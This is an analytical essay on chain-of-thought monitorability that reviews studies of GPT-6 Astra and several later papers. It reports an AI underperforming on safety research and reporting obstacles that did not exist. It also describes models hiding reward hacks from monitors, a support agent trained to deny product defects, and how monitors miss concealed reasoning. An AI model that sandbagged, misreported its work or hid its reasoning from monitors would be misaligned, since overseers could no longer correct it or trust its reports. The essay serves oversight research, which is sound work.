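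The most relevant unprompted case comes from OpenAI's own safety research. thezvi's *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks* recounts that OpenAI's researchers noticed Astra abandoning working solutions and reporting obstacles that did not exist or that it had caused. In most of these sessions, the CoT contained no obvious decision to underperform, and OpenAI's misalignment monitors did not flag the behaviour as misalignment.

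The researchers then built pairs of coding tasks that differed only in their stated purpose. Astra completed about 10% of the items on a hidden marking scheme when the task was described as safety research, and about 16% when it was described as capabilities work. Adding an instruction to be careful widened the gap by half, to about nine percentage points if the starting gap was the six points between those figures. GPT-5.6 Sol did not show the effect.

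Marcus Williams of OpenAI said there was no evidence that the underperformance was strategic. He thinks a simpler explanation is that the model treats these tasks as suspicious but avoids refusing openly. The reasoning gives this some support, because it often contained a brief ethical doubt even when it contained no decision. The missing decision is a real failure of monitoring, since nobody asked Astra to underperform or to leave its decision out. But it doesn't show that Astra used its control over the CoT to hide the decision, because models with hardly any such control also left out the hints that had changed their answers.

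### Harder problems without written reasoning

A model that can solve a problem without writing anything can leave a monitor uninformed even if it can't control its CoT. In May 2026, *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues), a report from the UK's AISI, drew on 25 expert interviews and predicted that the foundations of AI oversight would probably erode without effective intervention. AISI then tracked the properties that make models monitorable as it tested new models before release. In December, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reported that many of these properties were weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

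The largest change was on mathematics problems that models had to answer without writing out any working. AISI rated each problem's difficulty by estimating how long a student who is strong at competition mathematics would take to solve it. Astra solved problems rated at about 40 minutes, while the best earlier model reached about 6 minutes, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings.

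Other researchers found a similar gap. Understanding AI's *OpenAI’s ironic credibility problem* cites an independent test in which Astra's odds of completing a reasoning task without a CoT were 8.6 times those of the next best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. If Fable solved 20% of a set of tasks (odds of 0.25), Astra would solve about 68% (odds of 2.15).

These results weaken the strongest argument for CoT monitoring, which is that a model has to write out its thinking when a task is hard enough. The argument still holds, but only for harder tasks than before. Astra may now be able to decipher internally some of the clues that the models METR tested in 2025 had to work through in writing.

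How this applies to misbehaviour is less clear. A 40-minute mathematics problem has one self-contained answer, whereas sabotaging a software project may take many decisions that depend on what happens along the way. A model may be able to make each decision without writing out its reasoning, but it still has to act on those decisions, and its actions leave a record.

AISI also asked models to leave specified content out of their reasoning. Recent models did this better than earlier ones but still had difficulty sustaining it when the reasoning ran to tens of thousands of words. AISI limits this finding to tests with explicit instructions and gives no figures for how often models leave content out in ordinary use.

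### OpenAI's study of the causes

In November 2026, OpenAI published its own investigation of what had changed between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra. The paper, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki et al., 2026), measured how pretraining, architecture, reinforcement learning and training data generated by other models each affected a model's ability to reason without a CoT and its control over the CoT it does write. Better pretraining and some architectural changes improved reasoning without a CoT, while reinforcement learning and model-generated data could increase control. The researchers call both measures imperfect proxies for monitorability, but conclude that models will become harder to monitor through their CoT as developers scale them up.

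The pretraining result concerns perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next token of a text before any further training. For a text of N tokens,

log-perplexity = −(1/N) Σ log p(tokenᵢ | the tokens before it)

where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* gives OpenAI's values on its main evaluation set as about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. A more recent model at about 0.76 began answering long-standing open questions in mathematics. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability for the correct token (a geometric average) rose from 37% to 40% and then to 47%.

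The link with unwritten reasoning may arise partly because texts often state a result without the working. To predict the result, a model has to do some of that working internally, and a model that predicts better has probably learned to do more of it. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects evidence of a strong correlation between the perplexity of base models and what their fine-tuned versions can do without a CoT. We can't tell from the correlation how much perplexity contributes by itself, because newer models usually differ in size, data and architecture as well. But if the link is causal, some loss of monitorability comes with the same progress that makes models more useful, even if nobody grades their reasoning.

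In November, OpenAI found that reinforcement learning can increase control. This seems to contradict the March study, in which the control score of OLMo-3-7B-RL-Zero-Math fell by more than a factor of ten during reinforcement learning.

Both findings can be true because they concern different training. The March result comes from one small model trained on mathematics. The November study covers a line of frontier models and claims only that reinforcement learning can have this effect, so other runs could have the opposite effect. Developers can no longer rely on the reassuring generalisation from March that control falls as reinforcement learning continues. The amount of training alone doesn't predict whether control will rise or fall, so developers have to measure it during each run.

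Another concern with model-generated data is that a new model can inherit reasoning habits from older ones, as Claude Mythos Preview may have done. An increase in control that comes from such data could therefore reflect pressure on a model several generations earlier.

### The dispute over recurrent depth

Architecture is the most contested of the four influences because Astra uses a technique called recurrent depth. The model sends information from a later layer back to an earlier one before it writes a token, so it uses some layers at least twice. Understanding AI gives the example of a 100-layer model looped twice, which might reason nearly as well as a 200-layer model while using less memory.

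This affects how much a model has to write. In a model with L layers, each used r times, the longest chain of consecutive steps that fits into n tokens is roughly

L × r × n

A calculation that takes 10,000 consecutive steps would need at least 100 tokens in a 100-layer model that uses each layer once per token, and at least 50 if the model uses each layer twice. Real models write far more than this minimum, but extra depth reduces how much reasoning has to appear in text.

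Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, responded that the depth of computation in OpenAI's frontier models, including Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. By the calculation above, looping could at most halve the minimum number of tokens compared with GPT-4. *Astra is hard to monitor* reports that in September OpenAI attributed the decline to the general increase in capability and said that neither architectural changes, including recurrent depth, nor direct pressure on the CoT had caused it.

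One objection in that post is that OpenAI's explanation doesn't consider pretraining data, which may now contain many examples of AI companies monitoring CoTs. Another is that if capability alone is responsible, that is worse news than an architectural cause, since a developer can choose another architecture but will not choose a less capable model. Other critics worry more about later models than about Astra, because if a modest amount of looping makes a model smarter and cheaper to run, companies have a reason to use more of it.

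OpenAI's November finding that some architectural changes improve reasoning without a CoT makes its September position harder to accept in its strongest form. The two don't strictly conflict, because a technique can improve such reasoning in general and still account for only a small part of the change in one model. Pachocki's factor of two limits how much extra depth Astra has, but not how much better it uses that depth, and even a small increase in depth might let it solve many more problems without a CoT. The direct test would be to train two models to the same perplexity, identical except that only one uses looping, and compare how difficult a problem each can solve without a CoT.

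### The dismissal of three safety researchers

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. All three had co-written *Chain of Thought Monitorability* while working for other organisations. Pachocki, who was already at OpenAI, also co-wrote it. The paper asked developers to publish monitorability results and consider them when deciding whether to train or deploy a model. Constantin (2026) had pointed out in September, in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, that people on both sides of the argument about Astra had co-written the paper.

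Understanding AI reports what Korbak, Balesni and Wang said about their dismissals. Korbak said OpenAI told him verbally that the reason was how he had communicated with METR, which OpenAI had invited to investigate the Hugging Face incident. He said talking to METR was his job. Balesni said OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He denied sharing any of the company's intellectual property. Wang said the only reason OpenAI gave was access to an executive's email. According to Wang, OpenAI had granted that access for recruiting and had not acted on a request to remove it, and Wang told the executive within minutes of opening a sensitive message by mistake.

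The researchers connect their dismissal to their work on monitorability. Korbak said he believed OpenAI fired him because he had been warning for months that developers were losing the ability to monitor what agents think. Balesni said the three had been pushing for industry-wide commitments to preserve that ability. They also denied rumours that they were the source for The Information's report about Astra's reasoning.

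OpenAI said its investigation had confirmed that the three researchers mishandled sensitive information in violation of company policies. After the researchers disputed this in an open letter, OpenAI's research leaders called their conduct a "significant breach of trust". The leaders said the decisions had nothing to do with raising safety concerns or speaking out, and that the company encourages internal discussion of such issues.

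It is unclear from the public statements which account is right. Understanding AI notes that a company that had retaliated against its staff would have a reason to deny it. Employees dismissed for mishandling information might likewise prefer to attribute their dismissal to their safety work. The answer matters for whether OpenAI's remaining staff feel able to report problems with monitoring. It has little bearing on whether Astra is harder to monitor, since OpenAI reports this in its own system card.

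Both sides want AI developers to accept limits, but they disagree about how far OpenAI has already gone in the wrong direction. In their letter, the researchers ask companies to avoid developments that further reduce monitorability while they still rely on it for safety. Pachocki has proposed that developers agree on limits, based partly on perplexity, and not cross them until their ability to understand and monitor AI reaches a concrete milestone.

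### How much training pressure explains

Google's safety card for Gemini 4 Argon, quoted by Cheng, gives a small example of what happens when the reward puts direct pressure on the reasoning. The example comes from an existing training run that was not part of any production model. During the run, features of solutions associated with reward hacking became 26% more common, while words associated with hacking became 61% rarer in the reasoning. The share of hacks not mentioned in the CoT rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% at the end. In a comparable run where the grader could no longer see the reasoning, the rate at which models mentioned hacking stayed roughly constant.

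Suppose the number of hacks also rose by 26%, from 100 to 126. The number mentioned in the reasoning would fall from about 89 to 80, and the number left unmentioned would rise from 11 to 46. A monitor that relied on those mentions would flag slightly fewer hacks, which would look like an improvement, while the model was hacking more. The comparison run is good evidence that the pressure caused the change, although it was small and the two runs may have differed in other ways.

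Astra's best-documented change is its ability to solve competition mathematics problems without a CoT. This is much easier to explain by better pretraining and a deeper architecture than by pressure to conceal, because nobody is known to have penalised Astra for writing out mathematics, and leaving out the working hides nothing a monitor would flag. Astra's control over its CoT is harder to attribute, because reinforcement learning and model-generated data can both increase it, and either could unintentionally put some pressure on the reasoning.

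OpenAI's denial of direct pressure also doesn't cover indirect pressure, such as penalties on answers and training on transcripts from earlier models. To measure how much these indirect pressures contributed to the decline, OpenAI would have to train versions of the same model with and without them, then compare how often each version's chain of thought mentions the same known misbehaviour. It could use smaller models, which would be much cheaper than retraining Astra, but the result might not hold at Astra's size.

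## Training a model to be readable again

When training has made a model's reasoning less informative, further training might make it informative again. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, published in October 2026, Anwar and colleagues tried this on three such models. One had learned to conceal its hacks from a monitor, another had learned to write short CoTs, and the third had been trained on documents that described a monitor. The researchers repaired all three with the same reward, which requires neither a monitor's verdicts nor labels for misbehaviour.

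### Reasoning that helps a monitor incidentally

A neural network turns its input into a series of intermediate representations, which training shapes to help produce the output. Anwar and colleagues treat the CoT as another of these representations. People can read it because it is in ordinary language, but training shapes it to help produce outputs that earn reward, and its usefulness to a monitor is incidental.

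They compare monitoring to transfer learning, where a representation learned for one task is reused for another. This works only if the representation keeps the information the new task needs. On the prime-number task, the CoT helps the model work out what program to write, whereas a monitor needs to know whether the program is meant to work for every number. Sometimes the same sentences help with both. This would explain why monitors do well on some tasks and badly on others, and why, as *Monitorability as a Free Gift* found, the gains from ordinary reinforcement learning depend so much on the training data.

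The repair aims to make the CoT informative about the output in general. A developer could instead train directly for the monitor's task, using labelled examples of misbehaviour, but that requires knowing what to look for. Much of the appeal of reading a CoT is that it might reveal a problem nobody anticipated.

This target is broader than what a monitor needs. In their earlier paper on information theory, Anwar and colleagues split the information into two parts:

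I(O; Z | X) = I(Y; Z | X) + I(O; Z | Y, X)

Here X is the prompt, Z the CoT, O the output and Y the property that the monitor looks for, such as hacking. The left side is the total information the CoT gives about the output beyond what the prompt gives. The first term on the right is the part about Y, and the other term covers everything else, such as variable names. Training that raises the total could therefore produce a CoT that lists variable names but doesn't mention a hack. The paper proves that a CoT can't help even an ideal monitor if the total is zero, but a high total doesn't guarantee that it will.

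### The mutual-information reward

The reward is the mutual-information bonus that had limited hacking and concealment under monitor pressure on MBPP. For a prompt x with n sampled CoTs, rollout i earns

rᵢ = (1/|oᵢ|) × { log π(oᵢ | x, zᵢ) − log [ (1/n) Σₖ π(oᵢ | x, zₖ) ] }

where |oᵢ| is the length of the output in tokens and π is the model's own probability for it. The reward is high when the output is much likelier after its own CoT than it is on average after all the CoTs sampled for that prompt, including its own.

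Suppose the model attempts the prime-number task twice. CoT A describes testing for primes by trial division, and program A does this. CoT B describes a plan to return the right values for 7, 12 and 13, and program B does that. The probabilities in the table are far higher than they would be for a whole program, but only their ratios matter.

| | Probability after CoT A | Probability after CoT B | Average | Own CoT ÷ average | Logarithm |
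|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program A | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 1.6 | 0.47 |
| Program B | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.05 | 1.8 | 0.59 |

If each program is 50 tokens long, the rewards are about 0.009 and 0.012. If CoT B also described trial division and the model still hard-coded the values, both rewards would be close to zero. So the reward favours an openly stated hack over a concealed one, but it doesn't favour honest work over an open hack, which gets a slightly higher reward in the table.

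Besides this reward, the coding model's repair training used only a small reward for separating the reasoning from the code. The model got no reward for passing the tests or satisfying a monitor.

### Uninformative rollouts and private codes

Training could raise the average reward by making already informative CoTs more informative while leaving the worst ones unchanged. To prevent this, Anwar and colleagues cap the reward at the 75th percentile of each group, so that differences among the most informative CoTs don't affect the update, which concentrates on the rest. They also trained versions to maximise the average without the cap. On the compressed model, these did slightly worse in every comparison. For example, the lowest-rated CoT for each science question scored 3.06 out of 4 on average, compared with 3.19 with the cap.

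Because the reward favours a private code as readily as plain English, "use trial division" could come to precede hard-coded programs. The researchers therefore penalise changes in which outputs follow a given CoT, compared with the model before the repair. For one prompt and one CoT, the measure of change is

χ² = Σ [ p_new(o) − p_old(o) ]² / p_old(o)

summed over the possible outputs o. Suppose that after a certain CoT, the old model wrote an honest program 90% of the time and a hard-coded one 10% of the time. A shift to 70% and 30% gives 0.04/0.9 + 0.04/0.1 ≈ 0.44, just over the average budget of 0.4 that the researchers chose for the coding model. Reversing the meaning of the CoT, so that a hard-coded program follows it 90% of the time, gives about 7.1.

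The penalty doesn't restrict which CoTs the model writes. The model can stop describing trial division before a hack, or stop hacking, as long as readers can still interpret each CoT much as they did before. The limit is also soft, because training raises the penalty's weight when the measured change exceeds the budget and lowers it when the change is below the budget.

### The coding model

The first repair started from the model that had learned to conceal its hacks on MBPP under monitor pressure. After 3,000 steps, the researchers tested it on the same 192 problems they had used before the repair. The third column covers attempts that were neither hacks nor true solutions, and so must have failed the visible tests.

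| | Hacking | Truly solved | Failed the visible tests | Recall on hacks | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before repair | 86.3% | 11.2% | 2.5% | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| Reward without the limit (3 runs) | 10.7% | 20.7% | 68.6% | 54.5% | 20.1% |
| Reward with the limit (5 runs) | 26.6% | 48.6% | 24.8% | 37.4% | 3.9% |

The reward without the limit gave the lowest hacking rate, but mostly because the model stopped writing programs that worked. That model's g-mean² is still higher, roughly 0.44 compared with 0.36, so a developer choosing between the two by that score alone would pick the model that fails two-thirds of its tasks.

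With the limit, an average run produced about 205 hacks in 768 attempts, down from 663. The monitor flagged about 74 of the 205 hacks and raised about 22 false alarms. Total flags rose from 12 to about 95, even though hacking fell by more than two-thirds. Someone watching only the number of flags would have concluded that the repair had made the model worse.

### The compressed model

Developers often train models to write shorter CoTs because long ones are slow and expensive. To study what this removes, Anwar and colleagues trained GPT-OSS-120B on science questions with a reward for correct answers. When every answer in a group was correct, they also penalized responses longer than the median, by up to 1 point for the longest. This encourages the model to drop anything it doesn't need to reach the answer, including steps that a reader needs to follow the reasoning.

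After 200 steps, the median CoT length on the GPQA-Diamond science questions had fallen from 881 tokens to 261. Another model, GPT-5.6-Luna, rated each CoT from 0 to 4 for legibility and for how completely it covered the steps to the answer. The geometric mean of the two ratings fell from 3.794 to 3.480.

The repair raised the monitorability score to 3.657, recovering 56.3% of the loss from compression. The median length rose by 123 tokens to 384, so the model kept 80.2% of the 620 tokens saved by compression. On AIME mathematics problems, which were not part of the training, the repair recovered only 23.6% of the lost monitorability. Compression had also lowered AIME accuracy from 77.9% to 58.8%, and the repair raised it to 64.2%.

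These ratings are weak evidence about monitoring, because no monitor had to detect anything. On MBPP, a similar judge had given higher completeness ratings to the models whose reasoning misled the monitor.

The researchers also tested whether the written reasoning affected the answer. They cut each CoT at every eighth sentence, had the model continue 32 times from each cut, and looked for stretches of text that changed the chance of reaching the original answer by more than 10 percentage points. Before compression, 41.9% of CoTs contained at least one such stretch. The share fell to 37.4% after compression and returned to 41.9% after the repair, but each figure is uncertain by about 7 points either way.

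A separate experiment tested something closer to misbehaviour. The researchers used the reward to train a small, undamaged DeepSeek model, then gave it harmful requests. Two monitors read part of each CoT and predicted whether the response would be unsafe. Their balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to safe and unsafe responses, rose by 3 to 11 percentage points across three benchmarks.

### The model trained on synthetic documents

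The third model's reasoning had deteriorated even though no reward had acted on it. Anwar and colleagues copied a set-up by Haskins and colleagues in which GPT-OSS-120B acts as a customer-support agent for an invented company, NovaTech. The system prompt contains internal engineering data, and a customer asks whether a product has a known defect. One set of synthetic documents taught the model to conceal defects. Another set described a CoT monitor and a threat to shut the model down if its reasoning revealed concealment. The documents contained no examples of obfuscated reasoning, but after training on them, the model kept denying defects and its CoT became less revealing.

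The table shows what happened in scenarios where a defect existed. The monitor saw the question and the CoT, but not the answer.

| | Denied the defect | Refused or evaded | Disclosed it | Recall on denials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.7% | 0.5% | 98.8% | Too few to measure |
| After the documents | 55.6% | 27.1% | 17.3% | 39.5% |
| Repaired with the limit | 24.5% | 0.8% | 74.6% | 93.1% |
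| Repaired without the limit | 0.0% | 0.0% | 100.0% | No denials left |

Recall still rose from 38.6% to 92.6% when the researchers counted only scenarios with denials both before and after the repair. The increase was therefore not merely a result of the remaining denials coming from easier scenarios.

The result is less stable than these averages suggest. Denials fell to 14.1% by step 500 but were back at 24.5% by step 700, with a standard error of 11 points. Removing the limit also helped here, although it ruined the coding model. This is probably because the model could always truthfully answer yes from what was in the prompt, whereas a correct program is much harder to produce, so this task depended less on abilities that the limit preserved.

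The researchers could not reproduce the original damage in two other models. Qwen3-32B learned to deny defects but not to obfuscate, and a 70-billion-parameter Llama model did not learn to deny defects. Documents about monitoring therefore don't always have this effect.

### Revelation and replacement

A CoT can become more informative in two ways, which Anwar and colleagues call revelation and replacement. In revelation, the model behaves as before but now states what it is doing. In replacement, the model changes its behavior and describes the new behavior accurately.

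Most of the improvement on MBPP came from replacement. The monitor missed 654 hacks in 768 attempts before the repair and about 131 afterwards. If recall had stayed at 1.4%, the fall in hacking alone would have cut misses to about 202. Replacement therefore accounts for roughly 450 of the 523 fewer misses, and better detection of the remaining hacks accounts for about 70.

The figures from the experiment that combined CoTs from one version of the model with code from the other show where the correct programs came from:

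| | Code written by the old model | Code written by the repaired model |
|---|---|---|
| CoT from the old model | 12.0% solved | 10.8% solved |
| CoT from the repaired model | 47.6% solved | 48.2% solved |

The old model could already turn these CoTs into working programs, but it rarely wrote such CoTs. The researchers suggest that monitor pressure had made it hard for the model to produce openly described hacks, but it could still produce honest solutions, so the repair moved it towards those. If they are right, the outcome depends on what the damaged model can still do. A model that hacks because it can't solve the task might respond to the same reward by stating its hacks or by failing.

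Rerunning old tasks on a repaired model does not show whether the original model misbehaved. Suppose a company suspects that a coding model it has used for six months was hard-coding answers. The saved CoTs look reasonable, so the company repairs the model and reruns the old tasks. The repaired model reasons openly and writes correct programs. This shows that the repaired model can do the tasks, but the programs already in use may still contain hard-coded answers.

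Revelation would be more useful because the repaired model would repeat the hack and state it in its CoT. But that CoT would describe a new attempt, so the company would still have to check the old program. An investigator should therefore keep the original weights, rollouts and outputs, and run hidden tests on the outputs before anyone starts a repair.

### Methods that lean towards revelation

Reward description training, Yan and Hewitt's method, mostly led models to reveal their hacking. They still hacked nearly as often as before. Fu and colleagues tried three ways of training models to state how something added to the prompt had influenced them. In supervised fine-tuning, a copy of the model wrote explicit CoTs with extra guidance, and the model learned to imitate them without the guidance. In on-policy self-distillation, the guided copy scored the model's own CoTs token by token. In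 reinforcement learning, a larger model judged the CoT and the answer separately.

With three models and three monitors, this gave 27 comparisons. Monitorability rose in all 27 under the generous assumption about which cases the monitor had caught, and in 26 under the strict one. The largest gain came from reinforcement learning on a Mistral model, which raised monitorability from 0.46 to 0.76 (0.37 to 0.62 under the strict assumption).

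In one example, a model has to market a VPN app as private although the app collects user data, and it is told that honesty could reduce downloads. Before training, the model rejected the deception in its CoT but still promoted the app as private in its answer. After training with any of the three methods, it still promoted the app as private, but its CoT now gave the pressure for downloads as the reason. Each monitor flagged every trained model's CoT in all four samples, compared with at most one of four before training.

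The reinforcement learning reward could also teach a model to misbehave more often so that it has something to disclose. It gives +4 when the answer does what the added text pushes for and the CoT cites that text as the reason, −2 when only one of these is true, and 0 when neither is. The added text is often harmless, such as a medical finding, but in some training tasks it pushes the model to deceive someone or to answer wrongly on purpose. In those tasks, an honest answer scores 0, while a deception openly explained in the CoT scores +4. The repair by Anwar and colleagues avoids that particular incentive because it doesn't specify which behaviour the CoT should predict.

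### Whether trained openness can be trusted

Even after the repair, the monitor missed about 63% of the coding model's hacks. The monitor was a frozen copy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the same kind the model had originally learned to fool. A stronger monitor might catch more, both before and after the repair, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the missing evidence the repair restored to the text.

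In Anwar and colleagues' MBPP runs with monitor pressure, mutual information and monitor accuracy fell together, with an average correlation of 0.84. When they added the mutual-information reward, the correlation dropped to 0.19. Accuracy stayed high in those runs and had less room to vary, which explains some of the drop. Still, once a model has been trained on this reward, a developer can't infer from a high mutual-information score that the monitor is working.

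A model may also raise the score in ways that don't help a reader. To test this, Anwar and colleagues told GPT-OSS-120B during training that the grader rewarded reasoning that made the answer predictable. The share of CoTs that stated the answer at least twice rose from 3.8% to 55.1%, and the mutual-information estimate rose by about a quarter, though repeating the answer doesn't help a monitor determine how the model reached it. A judge found deliberate attempts to exploit the grader in only about 1% of rollouts, and the researchers concluded that current models don't game the reward much.

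Private codes are harder to rule out. One of the five small models that solved equations with this bonus while under pressure from a monitor ended up with reasoning the monitor couldn't decode. The limit on changing what follows from a CoT should discourage such codes, but Anwar and colleagues did not repeat the equation experiment with the limit in place. They also leave open whether the gains survive later training or renewed pressure to evade a monitor. If a developer makes a model readable again and then resumes the training that made it less readable, the old incentive returns.

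Fu and colleagues similarly caution that their gains don't establish greater faithfulness, and they did not test their models under instructions to conceal something. A model trained to explain itself may write convincing explanations on the kinds of task it was trained on but leave out the same things as before on other tasks. To check for this, a developer would need known misbehaviour of a kind not used in the repair, labels that don't depend on the CoT, and a monitor that the model has never been trained against.

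## Telling trained concealment from reasoning that was never complete

When a monitor misses 80 of 100 hacks, the remedy depends on why it missed them. If a penalty in training taught the model to leave the evidence out of its reasoning, the developer can remove the penalty. If the reasoning never contained the evidence, removing the penalty won't help, and the developer has to monitor something else, such as the model's actions.

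### Splitting up the miss rate

To measure what a penalty did, a developer can train two models from the same checkpoint, on the same tasks and for equally long, and apply the penalty to only one of them. The effect of the penalty is the difference in the monitor's recall on labelled hacks by the two models. If R₀ is recall before training, R_c is recall on the control and R_p is recall on the penalised model, the final miss rate has three parts:

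1 − R_p = (1 − R₀) + (R₀ − R_c) + (R_c − R_p)

Suppose a monitor catches 75% of hacks before training, 65% after training without the penalty, and 20% after training with it. Of the 80% it misses in the end, 25 percentage points were there before training, 10 come from training itself, and 45 come from the penalty. The first 25 include the monitor's own mistakes as well as reasoning that was already unfaithful.

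Someone who compared only the start and end of training would wrongly attribute the whole 55-point fall in recall, from 75% to 20%, to the penalty. The same comparison can also understate the penalty's effect, because ordinary training sometimes makes reasoning more informative. If recall on the control had risen to 85%, the penalty would account for 65 points.

We can't tell from these figures which misses the penalty caused. If we pair each of the penalised model's 100 hacks with a hack by the control on the same problem, the monitor misses 80 of the penalised model's hacks and 35 of the control's. It therefore misses only the penalised model's hack in at least 45 pairs, and in at most 65, because it catches only 65 of the control's hacks. The chance that the penalty caused any one of the 80 misses is then between 45/80 and 65/80, or 56–81%.

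With 100 labelled hacks from each model, the standard error of the 45-point difference is about 6 points, so the effect is clear. The 10-point difference from training itself has a similar standard error and could easily be due to chance. Collecting more rollouts doesn't remove the variation between training runs, which was large on Yan and Hewitt's coding task, so a developer needs several training runs of each version.

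### Which cases allow the comparison

Few of the cases supply everything this calculation needs.

| Case | Matched control | Labels independent of the reasoning | Measured baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hint tests (Chen and colleagues) | None for training | Yes, apart from chance switches | The test itself measures it |
| MBPP with a monitor in the reward (Anwar and colleagues) | Yes | Yes, a hidden test | From the control: recall of at least 92% |
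| Big-Math with a monitor in the reward (Anwar and colleagues) | Yes | Yes, the correct answer | From the control: recall of about 32% |
| Wrong rewards (Yan and Hewitt) | Yes, but it rarely hacks | Yes | Too few hacks at the start |
| Training run described in the Gemini 4 Argon card (Google) | A comparable run | Partly, from features of the solutions | Yes: 11.2% of hacks unmentioned |
| Claude Mythos Preview (Anthropic) | No | Yes, in SHADE-Arena | Earlier models only |
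| GPT-5.4 Thinking (OpenAI) | No, as OpenAI did not rerun its training | Yes, in the test suite | Yes, from earlier in training |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | No | Yes, in the test suite | Earlier models only |

The two experiments by Anwar and colleagues applied the same kind of pressure to models of the same size, but the monitor missed hacks for different reasons in each. On MBPP, it caught at least 92% of the control's hacks. Under pressure, its recall was at most 40%, even if it wrongly flagged every innocent rollout. The penalty therefore accounts for at least 52 percentage points of the miss rate. The true figure is probably nearer 90, since the monitor flagged few innocent rollouts in the run the researchers examined most closely.

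On Big-Math, the miss rate was already about 68% without the penalty, and the penalty added only 25–29 points, so most of the misses would have happened anyway. The figures don't show how much of the 68% was there before training.

Google's run comes closest to a full breakdown of the sources. At the end, 36.4% of hacks went unmentioned in the reasoning. About 11 percentage points of that were there at the start, almost none seem to come from training itself, and about 25 seem to come from the pressure. A monitor might still have caught some of the unmentioned hacks.

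A matched control can also produce too few hacks to measure a monitor's recall, as happened with Yan and Hewitt's controls, which hacked rarely or not at all. When a study tests a penalty, the control should keep the flawed reward and drop only the penalty, as it did on MBPP. Yan and Hewitt could not do this because they were testing the flawed reward itself. Instructing the controls to hack would have produced some examples, but models that follow such an instruction tend to mention it, which would make those hacks unusually easy for a monitor to catch.

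### What can spoil the comparison

The three parts always add up to the final miss rate, even if the two models' hacks have little in common. The hacks can differ, for example, because training changes which kinds a model uses. Suppose a monitor catches 90% of hacks that overwrite the tests and 15% of hacks that hard-code the answers. If 80 of 100 hacks overwrite the tests and the other 20 hard-code the answers, the monitor's recall is 75%. If training changes the split to 10 and 90, recall falls to 22.5%, even though the model still describes each kind of hack at the same rate as before.

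To check for this, a developer can calculate recall separately for each kind of hack, then compare the two models as if both had used the same mix of hacks. A shift towards hacks that are harder to spot may be a harmful effect of the penalty, but it isn't a loss of content from the reasoning.

*Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi, 2026) tests detectors on about 1,300 CoTs that people labelled as faithful or unfaithful. A language model judge detected unfaithful CoTs with an AUC of 0.83 when the answer was correct but only 0.68 when it was wrong, and 69% of the unfaithful CoTs came with wrong answers. A model could therefore look harder to monitor simply because it began to make more mistakes.

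Label errors can also differ between the two models. On MBPP, an honest program with a bug can count as a hack, so a monitor that correctly clears it appears to have missed one. The models under pressure solved far more problems than the control, so they probably made more honest attempts and had more of them mislabeled as hacks. A developer can estimate how common these errors are by reading a sample of each model's apparent missed hacks.

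Shorter reasoning gives a monitor less to read, so the obvious check is to compare CoTs of similar length from both models, which can change the result completely. For example, Angdembay and colleagues tested a detector that counted reasoning steps unsupported by earlier ones. It seemed to work when answers were correct, but its performance fell to chance once they divided the count by the total number of steps, so it had mostly been measuring length.

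But if the penalty shortened the reasoning, matching on length hides part of the penalty's effect. Reporting the result both with and without matching is safer. A developer could also train a second control with a reward for brevity and no monitor, to measure how much recall is lost through shortening alone.

A model may also learn to carry out a hack without working it out in writing. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) distinguishes two routes by which a prompt can influence an answer, one through the CoT and one that bypasses it. To test whether the penalised model relies more on the second route, a developer can remove the CoT from both models and count how often each still hacks. If the rates are equal, a greater ability to hack without a CoT can't explain why only the penalised model leaves the hack out of its CoT.

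The monitor may miss hacks because the trained model writes in an unfamiliar way, for instance with heavy abbreviation. Running a stronger monitor on both models' reasoning can help to find such cases. If it raises recall from 20% to 50% on the penalised model and from 65% to 75% on the control, the gap shrinks from 45 points to 25, so about 20 points of the apparent effect came from the first monitor's difficulty with the text. A strong monitor may also flag a hack because the problem looks too hard to solve honestly, rather than because of anything in the CoT. Running it on the prompt without the CoT shows how often it can do that.

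Running these checks on successive checkpoints, as well as on the finished models, helps identify why recall dropped. If recall drops soon after the penalty begins, while reasoning length and the mixture of hacks stay the same, the penalty is the likely cause. If the reasoning gets shorter in both models before recall drops, training itself is a better explanation than the penalty. Checkpoints also reveal temporary improvements, such as the early fall in hacking on MBPP, that a test at the end would not show.

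### Looking for the hack in the activations

If the chain of thought doesn't mention the hack, the model may represent the hack internally without writing about it, or may not represent it at all. Activation probes, which are classifiers trained on a model's internal states, might distinguish these two cases.

In *Catching rationalization in the act*, Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) tested this on three models with at most 8 billion parameters. They added hints to multiple-choice questions and kept only the responses whose CoTs didn't mention the hint, according to a keyword filter. They then trained a probe on the activations at the end of the CoT to identify which option the hint had pointed to. The probe was right more than 86% of the time on the Qwen and Gemma models, compared with 20–25% by chance, but was less accurate on the Llama model.

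In one test on Qwen, the hint was easy to recover at the start of the CoT (99% accuracy), close to undetectable in the middle and easy to recover again near the end (95%). The researchers suggest that the model returns to the hint as it settles on an answer.

This is good evidence that a model can represent something it doesn't mention, but not that the representation determines the answer. The probe also recovered the hint when the model rejected it, which isn't surprising, since the hint was in the prompt. *Thought Branches* (2025) raises the possibility that a hint acts as a subtle bias that builds up mostly without appearing in the text. If so, there may be no separate thought about the hint for the model to leave out.

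Mirtaheri and Belkin therefore set a harder task. They used only cases where the model had chosen the hinted option, and the probe had to predict whether the model would have chosen it without the hint. Probes applied after the CoT did better than GPT-5-nano, which was given the whole CoT, and probes applied before the model had written anything did about as well as it. The comparison favours the probes somewhat, because they were trained on thousands of labelled examples, whereas GPT-5-nano is a small model that was given a short description of the hint.

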